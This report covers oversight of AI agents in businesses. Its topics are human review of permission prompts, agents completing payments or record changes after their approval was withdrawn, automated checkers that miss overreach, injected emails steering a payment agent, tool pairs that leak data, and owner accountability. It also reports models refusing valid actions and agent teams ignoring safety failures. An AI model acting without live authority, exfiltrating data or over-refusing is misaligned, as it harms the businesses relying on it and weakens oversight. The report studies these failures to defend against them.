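Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the company's August figures. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many users stop reviewing single actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Digital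 Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. Watching and interrupting can work well for code, which a developer can usually restore, but not for a payment that has already gone through.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher, because people were reporting on themselves. But 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

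Careless review is only one reason that approving single actions can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

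Anthropic measured how well people review permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

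Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to replace most of the prompts with its checker. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them careless. People who click quickly may also see more prompts, so tiredness might not explain the whole decline. But the gap is very large, so these objections may not fully explain it.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group, which first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, saw about 11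 prompts instead of 18, but its blocking rate was around 20 percentage points lower.

The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 81% of them, and usually said yes when asked. Its members approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

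### What a low rejection rate means

If the clerk rejects four of 400 requests in two months, the agent may be very good, or the clerk may not be reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from other reviewers'.

These figures can suggest that a review was careless, but they can't show whether it was adequate. A clerk who spends three seconds on each request probably isn't looking at the invoice, but one who spends two minutes may be checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

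Planting test cases is a better way to find out. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend adding known errors to the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Over the same two months, the company could plant 20 false requests, such as an invoice for chairs that never arrived. The clerk should know that tests happen but not which requests are tests, and the payment service must block the planted payments even if the clerk approves them.

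If the clerk catches 18 of the 20, a catch rate of 90%, then four rejections of real requests suggest that about 4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 4.4 real requests were bad, so the agent is probably good. If the clerk catches only four of the 20, the same four rejections suggest about 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 bad requests, 16 of which the company paid.

Planted errors give a fair measure of the catch rate only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Twenty cases also give only a rough estimate, since catching 18 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

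### When authority ends before the action takes effect

Even careful consent can become invalid before the agent uses it. Suppose the clerk approves the £740 payment at 10:05, but the payment service is busy and the agent has to retry. At 10:06 the supplier rings to say the chairs are out of stock, and the clerk withdraws consent, but the agent tries the payment again at 10:07.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes. Five models each did 18 tasks that involved changing records in other systems. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the test software withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on, such as the version of a record. Each task was run once with each of two such changes, giving 36 runs per model under each of three conditions: the agent received no signal, received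 a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority. Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider refused to answer in the remaining runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
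| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The results in the first column are partly due to the limits of the agent's tools, none of which could have revealed the change in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal. In the other 14, the agent's reading or waiting tools could have revealed it, but the models still often went ahead. Fable did so least often, in six of 11 answered runs, and Gemma most often, in 13 of 14.

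A notice prevented almost all failures by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

Making models more cautious can also make them refuse acceptable actions. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro told the models outright when a record was no longer valid. GPT went ahead in only 4 of 215 such cases, but it also refused to proceed in all 54 cases where nothing was wrong.

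Counting completed tasks wouldn't reveal the problem either. On three customer service tasks from an established benchmark, four of the models completed every task after losing authority. They still received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

An agent that checks for changes can't fully solve this, because the clerk may withdraw consent after the agent's last check. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, paused for approval and then ran the action without checking, or letting the model check, whether anything had changed. In one set of tests, all 28 actions that it ran this way lacked authority. When Santos-Grueiro added checks before the tool ran and in the receiving service, those checks stopped all 28 actions.

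The receiving service therefore has to check the approval as the money moves, rather than shortly before. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew authority between the check and the change, ordinary rechecks let the change through. As with the daily limit, the check and the payment need to be a single step that nothing can interrupt.

The service also has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose the clerk approves a payment, a buyer then amends the order, and the clerk approves the new version but later withdraws that second approval. If the service checks each condition separately, it might find that the first approval is still live and the second matches the current order, and make the payment even though no live approval covers that order.

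If a separate service stores the approvals, it can issue a permit for that exact payment, and the payment service uses up the permit as it pays. The permit should expire within about a second, because withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a permit already issued. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, a process of roughly 50 milliseconds took on average less than a millisecond longer with the shared checking software than with a simpler direct check.

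An agent can still do useful work after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and tried to publish the results to the live system after losing approval for it. The release service accepted all 12 attempts without an approval check and none with the check. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent instead published to a test area, which its instructions named as an approved fallback.

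The protected services were bound to score perfectly because they enforced the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the results. The tasks were also artificial, so they don't show how often companies withdraw approvals mid-task, but they do show that a company shouldn't rely on the agent to notice a withdrawal.

### More checkpoints or fewer prompts

IMDA wants people to approve consequential actions, with training for reviewers and regular audits of their decisions. A reviewer may have information the system lacks, such as that an order of chairs never arrived, and some mistakes are too serious to discover only after the agent has acted.

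Anthropic has moved towards fewer approval prompts. In August 2026 it announced that "auto mode" would become the default in Claude Code for several plans. In this mode, a second model checks riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If nobody is available, the program stops.

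Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The checker makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In these cases, it had usually detected the danger but treated earlier consent as covering the new action. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

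Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of actions. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. These results depend on the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan didn't measure in real people.

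The two positions overlap. IMDA also recommends automated monitoring, and Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and cap each reviewer's workload. It is harder to decide what to do when an automated check finds something suspicious. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model left the decision on all seven excessive actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If a company already knows that it never wants an action taken, the system should block it without asking anyone.

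For the invoice agent, the clerk should therefore never receive a request to allow a payment to an unregistered account. Lowering the limit from £500 to £100 would send the clerk many more routine invoices, and the clerk might notice fewer frauds as a result. A better first step would be to keep the limit and also request approval whenever a supplier's bank details have recently changed. If the clerk then starts missing more of the planted cases, the company is sending too many requests.

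## What a named owner does

If the clerk starts missing planted cases, someone has to notice, reduce the number of requests and tell the finance director if the risk has grown. In the example, that person is Ruth Ellison, the accounts payable manager, whom the approval record names as the agent's owner. Her job is to know whether the agent is still doing what the company approved, and to act if it isn't. She doesn't read every invoice or maintain the code.

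### From the first proposal to the last payment

The owner's work begins before the agent exists, when Ellison has to explain why the company needs it. "Small invoices take the clerk more than three hours a day" is a useful reason because someone can check it later. Fifty invoices a day at four minutes each take three hours and 20 minutes. "To make finance more efficient" is a weaker reason because people could keep repeating it even if the agent saved no time.

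Ellison then requests the agent's permissions. She knows the work, so she can explain that the agent needs to read purchase orders but never to edit them. She should also ask for the permissions to be reduced if the agent turns out to need less. If after two months it has never paid out more than £6,200 in a day, a daily limit of £7,000 would be enough, and the finance director, David Mercer, would be accepting £3,000 less risk.

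Once the agent is running, its alerts should go to Ellison. Suppose an email persuades the agent to try to pay an unregistered account, and the payment service refuses. The company has lost nothing, but the text of an email has changed what the agent did, which is one of the conditions for withdrawing the approval. Ellison has to stop the agent and tell Mercer, and she can only do that if the system sends her the refusal as well as logging it. Regulated financial firms will have another reason to notice such cases because, according to Legal 500, the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses.

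The nightly comparison script would detect a new tool or a different model. Ellison also reports changes it can't detect, such as a temporary worker taking over the morning check or the company starting to buy from a supplier who bills in small instalments.

The approval expires on 31 May 2027. In early May, Ellison should give Mercer the number of payments, the errors the clerk found, the results of the planted cases and a list of near-misses. She should also say whether the agent still saves enough time to be worth keeping. Mercer then decides whether to renew the approval, which lapses if neither of them acts. When the company no longer needs the agent, someone has to close its account, cancel its credentials and delete its memory, because a thief could use a forgotten account that can still make payments.

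Stopping the agent in a hurry is different, because Ellison must be able to do it without asking anyone. The payment service has to refuse every request from the agent's account, including payments already in the queue, because telling the agent to stop doesn't change its permissions. Even then, the company can't recall money that has gone out.

Stopping the agent also sends 50 invoices a day back to the clerk. If the clerk doesn't have three spare hours, Ellison may be tempted to let a doubtful agent run until the end of the week. She therefore needs a plan for doing the work by hand, and she should try it at least once. She could restart the agent herself after a false alarm, but if a condition for withdrawal has been met, only Mercer should be able to restart it, because he has to decide whether to accept the risk again.

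Suppose Ellison resigns and will leave on 31 March. Her successor needs to learn what the agent does and how to stop it, so replacing her name in the record isn't enough. In a proper handover, the successor would read the approval record and the list of unresolved problems, receive a test alert, and stop and restart the agent. The successor would then sign the record, and Ellison would lose her access. If nobody has taken the post by 31 March, Mercer should withdraw the approval, as the record requires. Holidays need a simpler handover, with a named deputy and written dates, so that two people don't each assume the other is watching the agent.

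### Owner, technical owner, approver and user

People often use "owner" for anyone closely involved with an agent. For the invoice agent, it helps to separate four roles:

| Role | Who | Can decide | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Ruth Ellison | Whether to propose, keep or stop the agent | To widen its limits |
| Technical owner | The developer who maintains it | How to repair faults without changing what the company approved | To add a tool |
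| Approver | David Mercer | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | To accept losses above his own £50,000 authority |
| User | The accounts clerk | Whether to pay a particular invoice above £500 | To let the agent do anything outside its approval |

In this report, "owner" on its own means the business owner, who knows different things from the technical owner. If the agent suddenly rejects 30 invoices in a morning, the developer, as technical owner, can find out that a new invoice layout caused the rejections, while Ellison, as business owner, can tell which invoices need paying today.

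PwC Singapore divides the duties for its report-drafting system similarly. Its use case owner has roughly Ellison's job, its developers have the technical owner's, and the staff who check the drafts are users. PwC's technology risk team gives advice, which isn't the same as accepting a risk, so a company that copies this arrangement needs to specify who the approver is.

A small company might make one person both business owner and technical owner. That person will know the agent well, but may be slow to report a fault in their own code. The approver should still be someone else.

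### How Microsoft's Entra records ownership

It helps if the system that manages an agent's account also records who is responsible for the agent, because a name in a document doesn't give anyone control over a running agent. Many companies manage employees' accounts with Microsoft Entra, and its Agent ID service does the same for agents. Microsoft advises giving each agent identity a designated party who is accountable for the agent's actions, access and security.

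Microsoft's terms are easy to confuse with the ones above. In Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an "owner" is a technical administrator who manages the agent's configuration and operation. A "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews. Ellison would therefore be the sponsor and the developer the owner. Only agents with their own user account have a "manager" field.

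Microsoft separates technical administration from business accountability so that people can oversee an agent without holding more permissions than they need. Ellison, for example, can review whether the agent should still have its credentials without having the right to change them. However, the separation isn't complete. The security company Semperis explains that an owner can manage credentials, change configuration, and replace other owners and sponsors. The developer could therefore remove Ellison as sponsor, perhaps by mistake. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, audit logs track administrative changes, so a company could alert both Ellison and Mercer to such a change.

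The sponsor's role also overlaps with the approver's. *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID*, by Guardz, another security vendor, lists approving longer access and authorising a suspension during an incident among the sponsor's tasks. If Ellison could extend the agent's access herself, she would be renewing approval for an agent that reduces her own workload. She should request the extension, and Mercer should decide whether to grant it.

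If a sponsor leaves and no one takes over, nobody reviews the agent's access or decides whether to extend it. The agent's technical owner can still disable the agent or name a new sponsor. The new sponsor should agree first, because otherwise the record may name someone who has never heard of the agent. Guardz describes sponsors as mandatory but also warns that an agent without one becomes "governance-invisible", so a company shouldn't assume that every agent has a sponsor. Guardz says the sponsor can also be a group, which keeps the field from going blank when one person resigns, though alerts sent to a group may well go unanswered.

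The stop control also needs care. Companies create agent identities in Entra from a template called a blueprint, and disabling a blueprint disables every identity made from it. If the invoice agent shares a blueprint with an agent that reminds customers to pay, disabling the blueprint would stop both. That might be right if the fault is in the blueprint, but if the fault is in the invoice agent alone, Ellison would want to disable only that agent.

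### How agents lose their owners

Resignation is the most obvious way for an agent to lose its owner, and one of the easier ones to catch. The company has to close the employee's account anyway, and a script can compare the list of leavers with the agent register. An internal move is harder to spot. If Ellison transfers to sales, her account stays active and her name still looks valid, although she no longer sees the invoices or has any reason to read the alerts.

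Other agents never had an owner. An employee might build one to sort a team's email, share it with colleagues and forget about it. A software supplier might add an agent to a product the company already uses, without anyone there deciding to introduce it. Agents can also create sub-agents with their own accounts. A sensible default is for a sub-agent to have the same owner as the agent that created it, but someone has to program the system to record this.

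Reliable counts of ownerless agents are hard to find. The vendor survey that ISACA cites comes close. It found that most organisations lacked formal policies for creating or removing AI identities, but it did not count agents without owners. Even a good policy doesn't guarantee that a company knows who owns its agents, and a company with only a few agents may know without one.

A company can measure its own position more directly by writing to the recorded owner of every running agent and asking them to confirm within a week that they still own it and know how to stop it. If it has 80 agents and gets 62 confirmations, 18 agents (22.5%) have no working owner, even if the register lists one. This would still miss agents that aren't in the register, so the company should also search its access system for accounts that behave like agents.

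An agent whose owner doesn't reply should lose its permissions after a short warning. This can be disruptive, especially if other work depends on it. But the people who depend on it will usually complain quickly, and one of them may be the right person to own it.

### What the FCA found in financial firms

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, which collects examples from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms test AI products. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication has 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. It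 covers AI that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions.

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the parts of the business they run, and to own its risks from the design stage. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that these managers must understand a model well enough to oversee it and challenge the people who build it, but don't have to be experts in how it works. The summary also advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. For the invoice agent, these would be Ellison and Mercer, respectively.

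National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes some firms that introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or to challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. For example, if the company had appointed Ellison six months after the invoice agent went live, she would have inherited a £500 limit without knowing who chose it or what it was meant to prevent. The developer might have been able to tell her, but might also have left by then.

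The FCA also found firms with no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposals before deployment. Such a panel can question a proposal that the agent's future owner is keen on, but someone still needs to watch the agent afterwards.

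Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to set up accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deploying agents. The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents so that they can monitor and manage them. An inventory will help with ownerless agents only if it lists each agent's current owner and someone checks that entry regularly.

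These findings show what can go wrong, but not how often. The FCA chose its examples to be useful to firms, and the Paypers reports that many firms still under-invest in governance but doesn't give a number. The FCA's publication applies to firms it regulates, so the invoice company could borrow its ideas but would have no duty to follow them.

### When a supplier runs or updates the agent

Ellison's job is much harder if another company runs the agent. She can't see the agent's configuration, so the nightly comparison may be impossible, and the supplier could replace the model without telling her. She still has to answer for the payments. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of firms and technology providers. The Paypers reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplies the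 AI.

The company therefore needs a contract that gives Ellison the information and control she would have if the agent were the company's own. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates and plan how to leave a supplier they depend on. The other terms below follow from the owner's duties, and the periods are only examples.

| What Ellison has to do | What the supplier should agree to |
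|---|---|
| Know what is running | State the current version of the model, instructions and tools |
| Report changes before they take effect | Give 30 days' notice of any change to those three |
| Find out whether a change is safe | Provide a test copy, and keep the old version running during the notice period |
| Notice problems | Report faults and security incidents within 24 hours, including relevant ones at other customers |
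| Explain a payment | Supply logs of every tool call, in a form the company can keep |
| Stop the agent | Provide a control that works at once, without a call to a help desk |
| End the arrangement | Return the company's records, delete the agent's memory and cancel its credentials |

Thirty days' notice won't work for an urgent security fix. The contract should let the supplier make such a fix immediately, as long as it tells Ellison at the same time, so that she can pause the agent until someone has tested it.

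A promise in a contract also needs checking. The National Law Review notes that some firms relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when that model was retired, while another designed its service so that it didn't depend on one provider. Doing the work by hand may be a good enough fallback for the invoice agent, but a bank that answers a million customers with one supplier's agent would need something faster.

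Small companies may not be able to negotiate any of this, because a large AI provider will probably offer only its standard terms. In that case, the company should keep as much control as possible on its own side. If its own payment service enforces the £500 limit and checks the supplier register, an unannounced model update might make the agent worse at reading invoices, but it can't raise the limit. Ellison can also stop the agent by having the payment service refuse its requests, even if the AI provider doesn't respond. If the company can't get notice of changes and can't enforce limits itself, it shouldn't let the agent make payments.

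### Can one person fairly answer for an agent?

A serious objection to naming a single owner is that many people contribute to what an agent does, and the one whose name is on the form may have had little influence over what went wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

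The same could happen to Ellison. Suppose an administrator enters the payment limit as £5,000 instead of £500, and nobody tests it. The agent then pays £4,800 for goods that never arrived. Ellison signed the record, so an angry director might blame her, although she couldn't see the payment service's settings. That would be unfair to her, and it would let everyone else stop looking for the cause, so the limit might stay at £5,000.

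Naming one owner makes it clear who has to act when something goes wrong. Sharing ownership among everyone involved would avoid singling out Ellison, but when the agent makes a strange payment at 16:30 on a Friday, the developer may assume that finance is dealing with it, and finance may assume that the developer is. Being the owner does not mean taking all the blame. The administrator still answers for the wrong limit, and Mercer still answers for accepting the risk without asking for a test.

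The objection does show that a signature isn't enough. Ellison needs alerts, logs and test results that she can understand. She also needs time. If looking after an agent properly takes half an hour a week, 40 agents take 20 hours, which is half a full-time job. A company that adds those 40 agents to a manager's existing duties has probably named a scapegoat. Finally, she needs the power to stop the agent without asking permission, and without being punished if the alarm turns out to be false.

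Before signing, a prospective owner can test whether they will have the information, time and authority to do the job by asking to see a recent alert, asking which duties they may drop to make room for this one, and stopping the agent. If the company refuses, they should decline the role. If no one suitable will accept it, the company shouldn't run the agent.

The National Law Review reports that the FCA looks for senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expertise where they need it. This is fairer than judging owners only by results. On that standard, Ellison would have a good answer if she had asked for the payment limit to be tested and the administrator had wrongly told her it had passed. But Law360's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* reports that legal experts want the FCA to close gaps that could leave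 senior managers liable for AI failures.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

An experiment with AI agents gives some support for putting one party in charge. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

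The agents had two goals that they couldn't both meet, so they had to choose which to favour. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatments, this costs (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

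Teams generally favoured safety less than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and when they found a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

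The researchers then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did telling them to escalate concerns to the project manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although the results were uneven on two of the five models. The only reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the project manager shared with the whole team.

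This fits the case for an owner with real authority and a clear approval record. It also suggests that making everyone responsible may not achieve much. But it is only indirect evidence about people, because the safety lead was a language model. It worked inside the team and could read the code and rewrite a faulty file within the same run. Ellison oversees the invoice agent from outside, alongside the rest of her job, for months at a time. She may be on holiday when it fails, and she can't repair it herself.

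The experiment also did not test anything like a moral crumple zone. An AI safety lead has no job or reputation to lose by reporting a fault, but Ellison does. If she expects to be blamed for every problem with the agent, she may be slower to report the next one.

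## Why an approval goes stale

Even a diligent owner can miss some problems, because the conditions behind an approval can change while the agent seems to work normally. Suppose that in February the invoice company opens a web portal where suppliers update their own bank details. The supplier register, which used to contain only bank accounts that finance staff had checked, now contains whatever suppliers enter. A fraudster breaks into one supplier's portal account, changes the bank details and emails a £480 invoice against a real order. The payment passes all the payment service's checks because the fraudster's bank account is now in the register.

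The agent still has exactly the permissions that David Mercer approved on 1 December, but he approved them on the understanding that someone had checked every account. His approval is now a *stale approval*, meaning that people still treat it as valid although the agent, its task or its surroundings no longer match what he assessed. The payment service can't detect this because it checks that the permission exists and hasn't expired, but not whether the reasons for granting it still hold.

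Zhang and Zhang compare this to a familiar software fault, in which a program checks a condition but acts after it has changed. The gap between check and action may last a minute when the clerk withdraws consent to a payment, but it can last for months with a standing approval.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make an approval stale into six classes. Here is how each might affect the invoice agent:

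| Class | Example | Why the approval may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state (the model, instructions, memory or code that choose the actions) | New instructions tell the agent to treat payment reminders as invoices | The agent may pay twice for the same delivery |
| Capability (tools, credentials and what they can reach) | A new credential opens every mailbox in the finance department | The agent can read emails about salaries |
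| Delegation (who does part of the work) | A developer has the agent send French invoices to another company's translation agent | Mercer never assessed the translation agent |
| Task or phase (what the work leads to) | Buyers start placing orders that require a deposit | The agent now pays before the goods arrive |
| Trust context (whose text influences the agent) | Suppliers, instead of staff, write the notes on purchase orders | A source that Mercer considered safe can now carry hostile instructions |
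| Enforcement (the checks and limits around the agent) | After an upgrade, two payment servers each apply their own £10,000 daily limit | The agent can spend £20,000 a day |

The classes overlap. The supplier portal changes the trust context because outsiders can now write to the register. It also weakens enforcement because checking an account against the register no longer proves much. Zhang and Zhang intend the list as a checklist of what to re-examine. Many changes in these classes are harmless, so a company also needs rules for deciding which ones leave an approval valid.

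Some changes leave an agent with more rights than it needs. If the company gives the invoice agent a tool that returns only whether a supplier is registered, the agent no longer needs to read the whole register. But nothing stops working if the administrator forgets to remove the old right, so it may stay in place until an attacker finds a use for it. Other changes replace one need with another. Zhang and Zhang describe a task that first requires reading a password stored on the computer and later calling an outside service. Neither set of rights contains the other, so a reviewer can't just ask whether the agent needs more access than before.

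Changes to enforcement need particular care because the other limits depend on it. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its authority ceiling however much it changes, provided the enforcement system checks every relevant action, correctly identifies what each action can do, and is outside the agent's control. If the invoice agent's ordinary rights included editing the payment service's settings, the proof would no longer apply.

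### When only the task changes

An approval can go stale even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent find out why a test is failing. The agent edits files and runs tests on the developer's machine with a tool that runs commands. Once the tests pass, it goes on to publish the corrected code with the same tool and a login already on the machine.

The model, instructions, memory and tools stay the same when an agent moves from testing code to publishing it, so a script that compared them every night would find no difference. But a mistake that would have affected one machine during testing can affect every customer once the code is published. Zhang and Zhang use a similar example to prove that the authority a task needs can change when only the task's phase does. They expect the same problem wherever the list of tools doesn't distinguish an irreversible stage of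 the work from an earlier one, such as sending a message from drafting it.

The deposits in the table are a slower version of this. When Mercer approved the invoice agent, suppliers sent invoices after delivering the goods, so a £400 payment usually settled a real debt. A £400 deposit uses the same tool, right and kind of purchase order, but the company may lose the money if the supplier goes out of business before delivering. Someone in purchasing would know about the new terms but might not realise that they affect an AI agent in finance.

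### Why a new tool adds more than itself

If a company adds an eleventh tool to an agent that has ten, a reviewer might think there is only one new thing to assess. But the agent can use tools together. With *n* tools, the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Adding an eleventh tool to an agent that has ten raises the number of possible pairs of tools from 45 to 55, and the number of possible groups of three from 120 to 165. Most of these combinations are harmless, but one of the new pairs may give the agent both access to private data and a way to send it out.

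Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a tool that checks suppliers' VAT numbers by fetching a web page. If the agent can choose the web address, it can include a supplier's bank account number in that address, and whoever runs the site will receive it, even though the tool changes nothing and sends no email. The tool that reads the supplier register is now more dangerous, although neither it nor its permission has changed, because the agent has a way to send out what it reads.

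Zhang and Zhang define an agent's effective authority as everything it could achieve by chaining permitted actions. They note that nobody can calculate this exactly in general, partly because an agent that can run commands can run any program and partly because the inner workings of outside services are hidden. A reviewer therefore has to overestimate it and will sometimes object to a harmless tool.

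The reviewer can study some of the ten new pairs more closely than others. If three of the existing tools read private data and the new one can send data out, those three pairs come first. For the VAT tool, the developer could hard-code the web address and let the agent supply only the VAT number, in the standard format, which leaves very little room to send other data.

This kind of review assumes that someone decides to add each tool. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work, instead of using a fixed set. New pairs of tools can then appear without a developer changing anything.

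### When an existing tool accepts more

A tool can also gain power through an update that looks routine. MCP servers publish an *input schema* for each tool, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. Programmers call an update *backward compatible* if every request that worked before still works. Such an update doesn't require anyone to rewrite anything, but it can also let the tool accept new, more dangerous requests.

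Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, give a real example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected anything else. In version 0.1.35, it also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Shells can interpret the same text differently. A company that had written rules about safe commands for one shell could no longer rely on them once the agent could choose another.

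To find out whether such changes were common enough to matter, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The sample included official reference servers and some of the most downloaded servers from other developers. The team then compared successive releases and counted each tool whose input schema had changed.

| Finding | Number of changes |
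|---|---|
| Tool's input schema changed | 1,197 |
| Change was backward compatible | 580 |
| Compatible change also widened what the tool accepts | 412 |
| Compatible change added or widened an argument that carries authority | At least 76 |

About 71% of the compatible changes let a tool accept something new, though many of these were trivial. The researchers define an argument as carrying authority if it can determine what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how a command runs. An argument that sets the number of search results, for example, does not carry authority.

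The figure of 76 came partly from human judgement. A program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes. Two of the researchers labelled a set of arguments separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Together they confirmed 66 of the flagged changes and found ten the program had missed. They looked for missed cases only among newly added arguments, so the true number may be higher.

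All 84 flagged changes came from six servers, and two of those accounted for 62. One of them, a server for automating mobile devices, had added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The official reference servers had no flagged changes. The study therefore shows that these updates happen in widely used software, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for MCP servers in general. It also left out servers that run remotely over the web.

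#### What approval software does about it

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for problems, as they stood on 30 September 2026. To test the products they could run, they built a server that changed a file-reading tool partway through a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description.

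| Product | What happens when a tool starts accepting more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | The agent can use the new version without a new approval | Test |
| MCP Python SDK | The same | Test |
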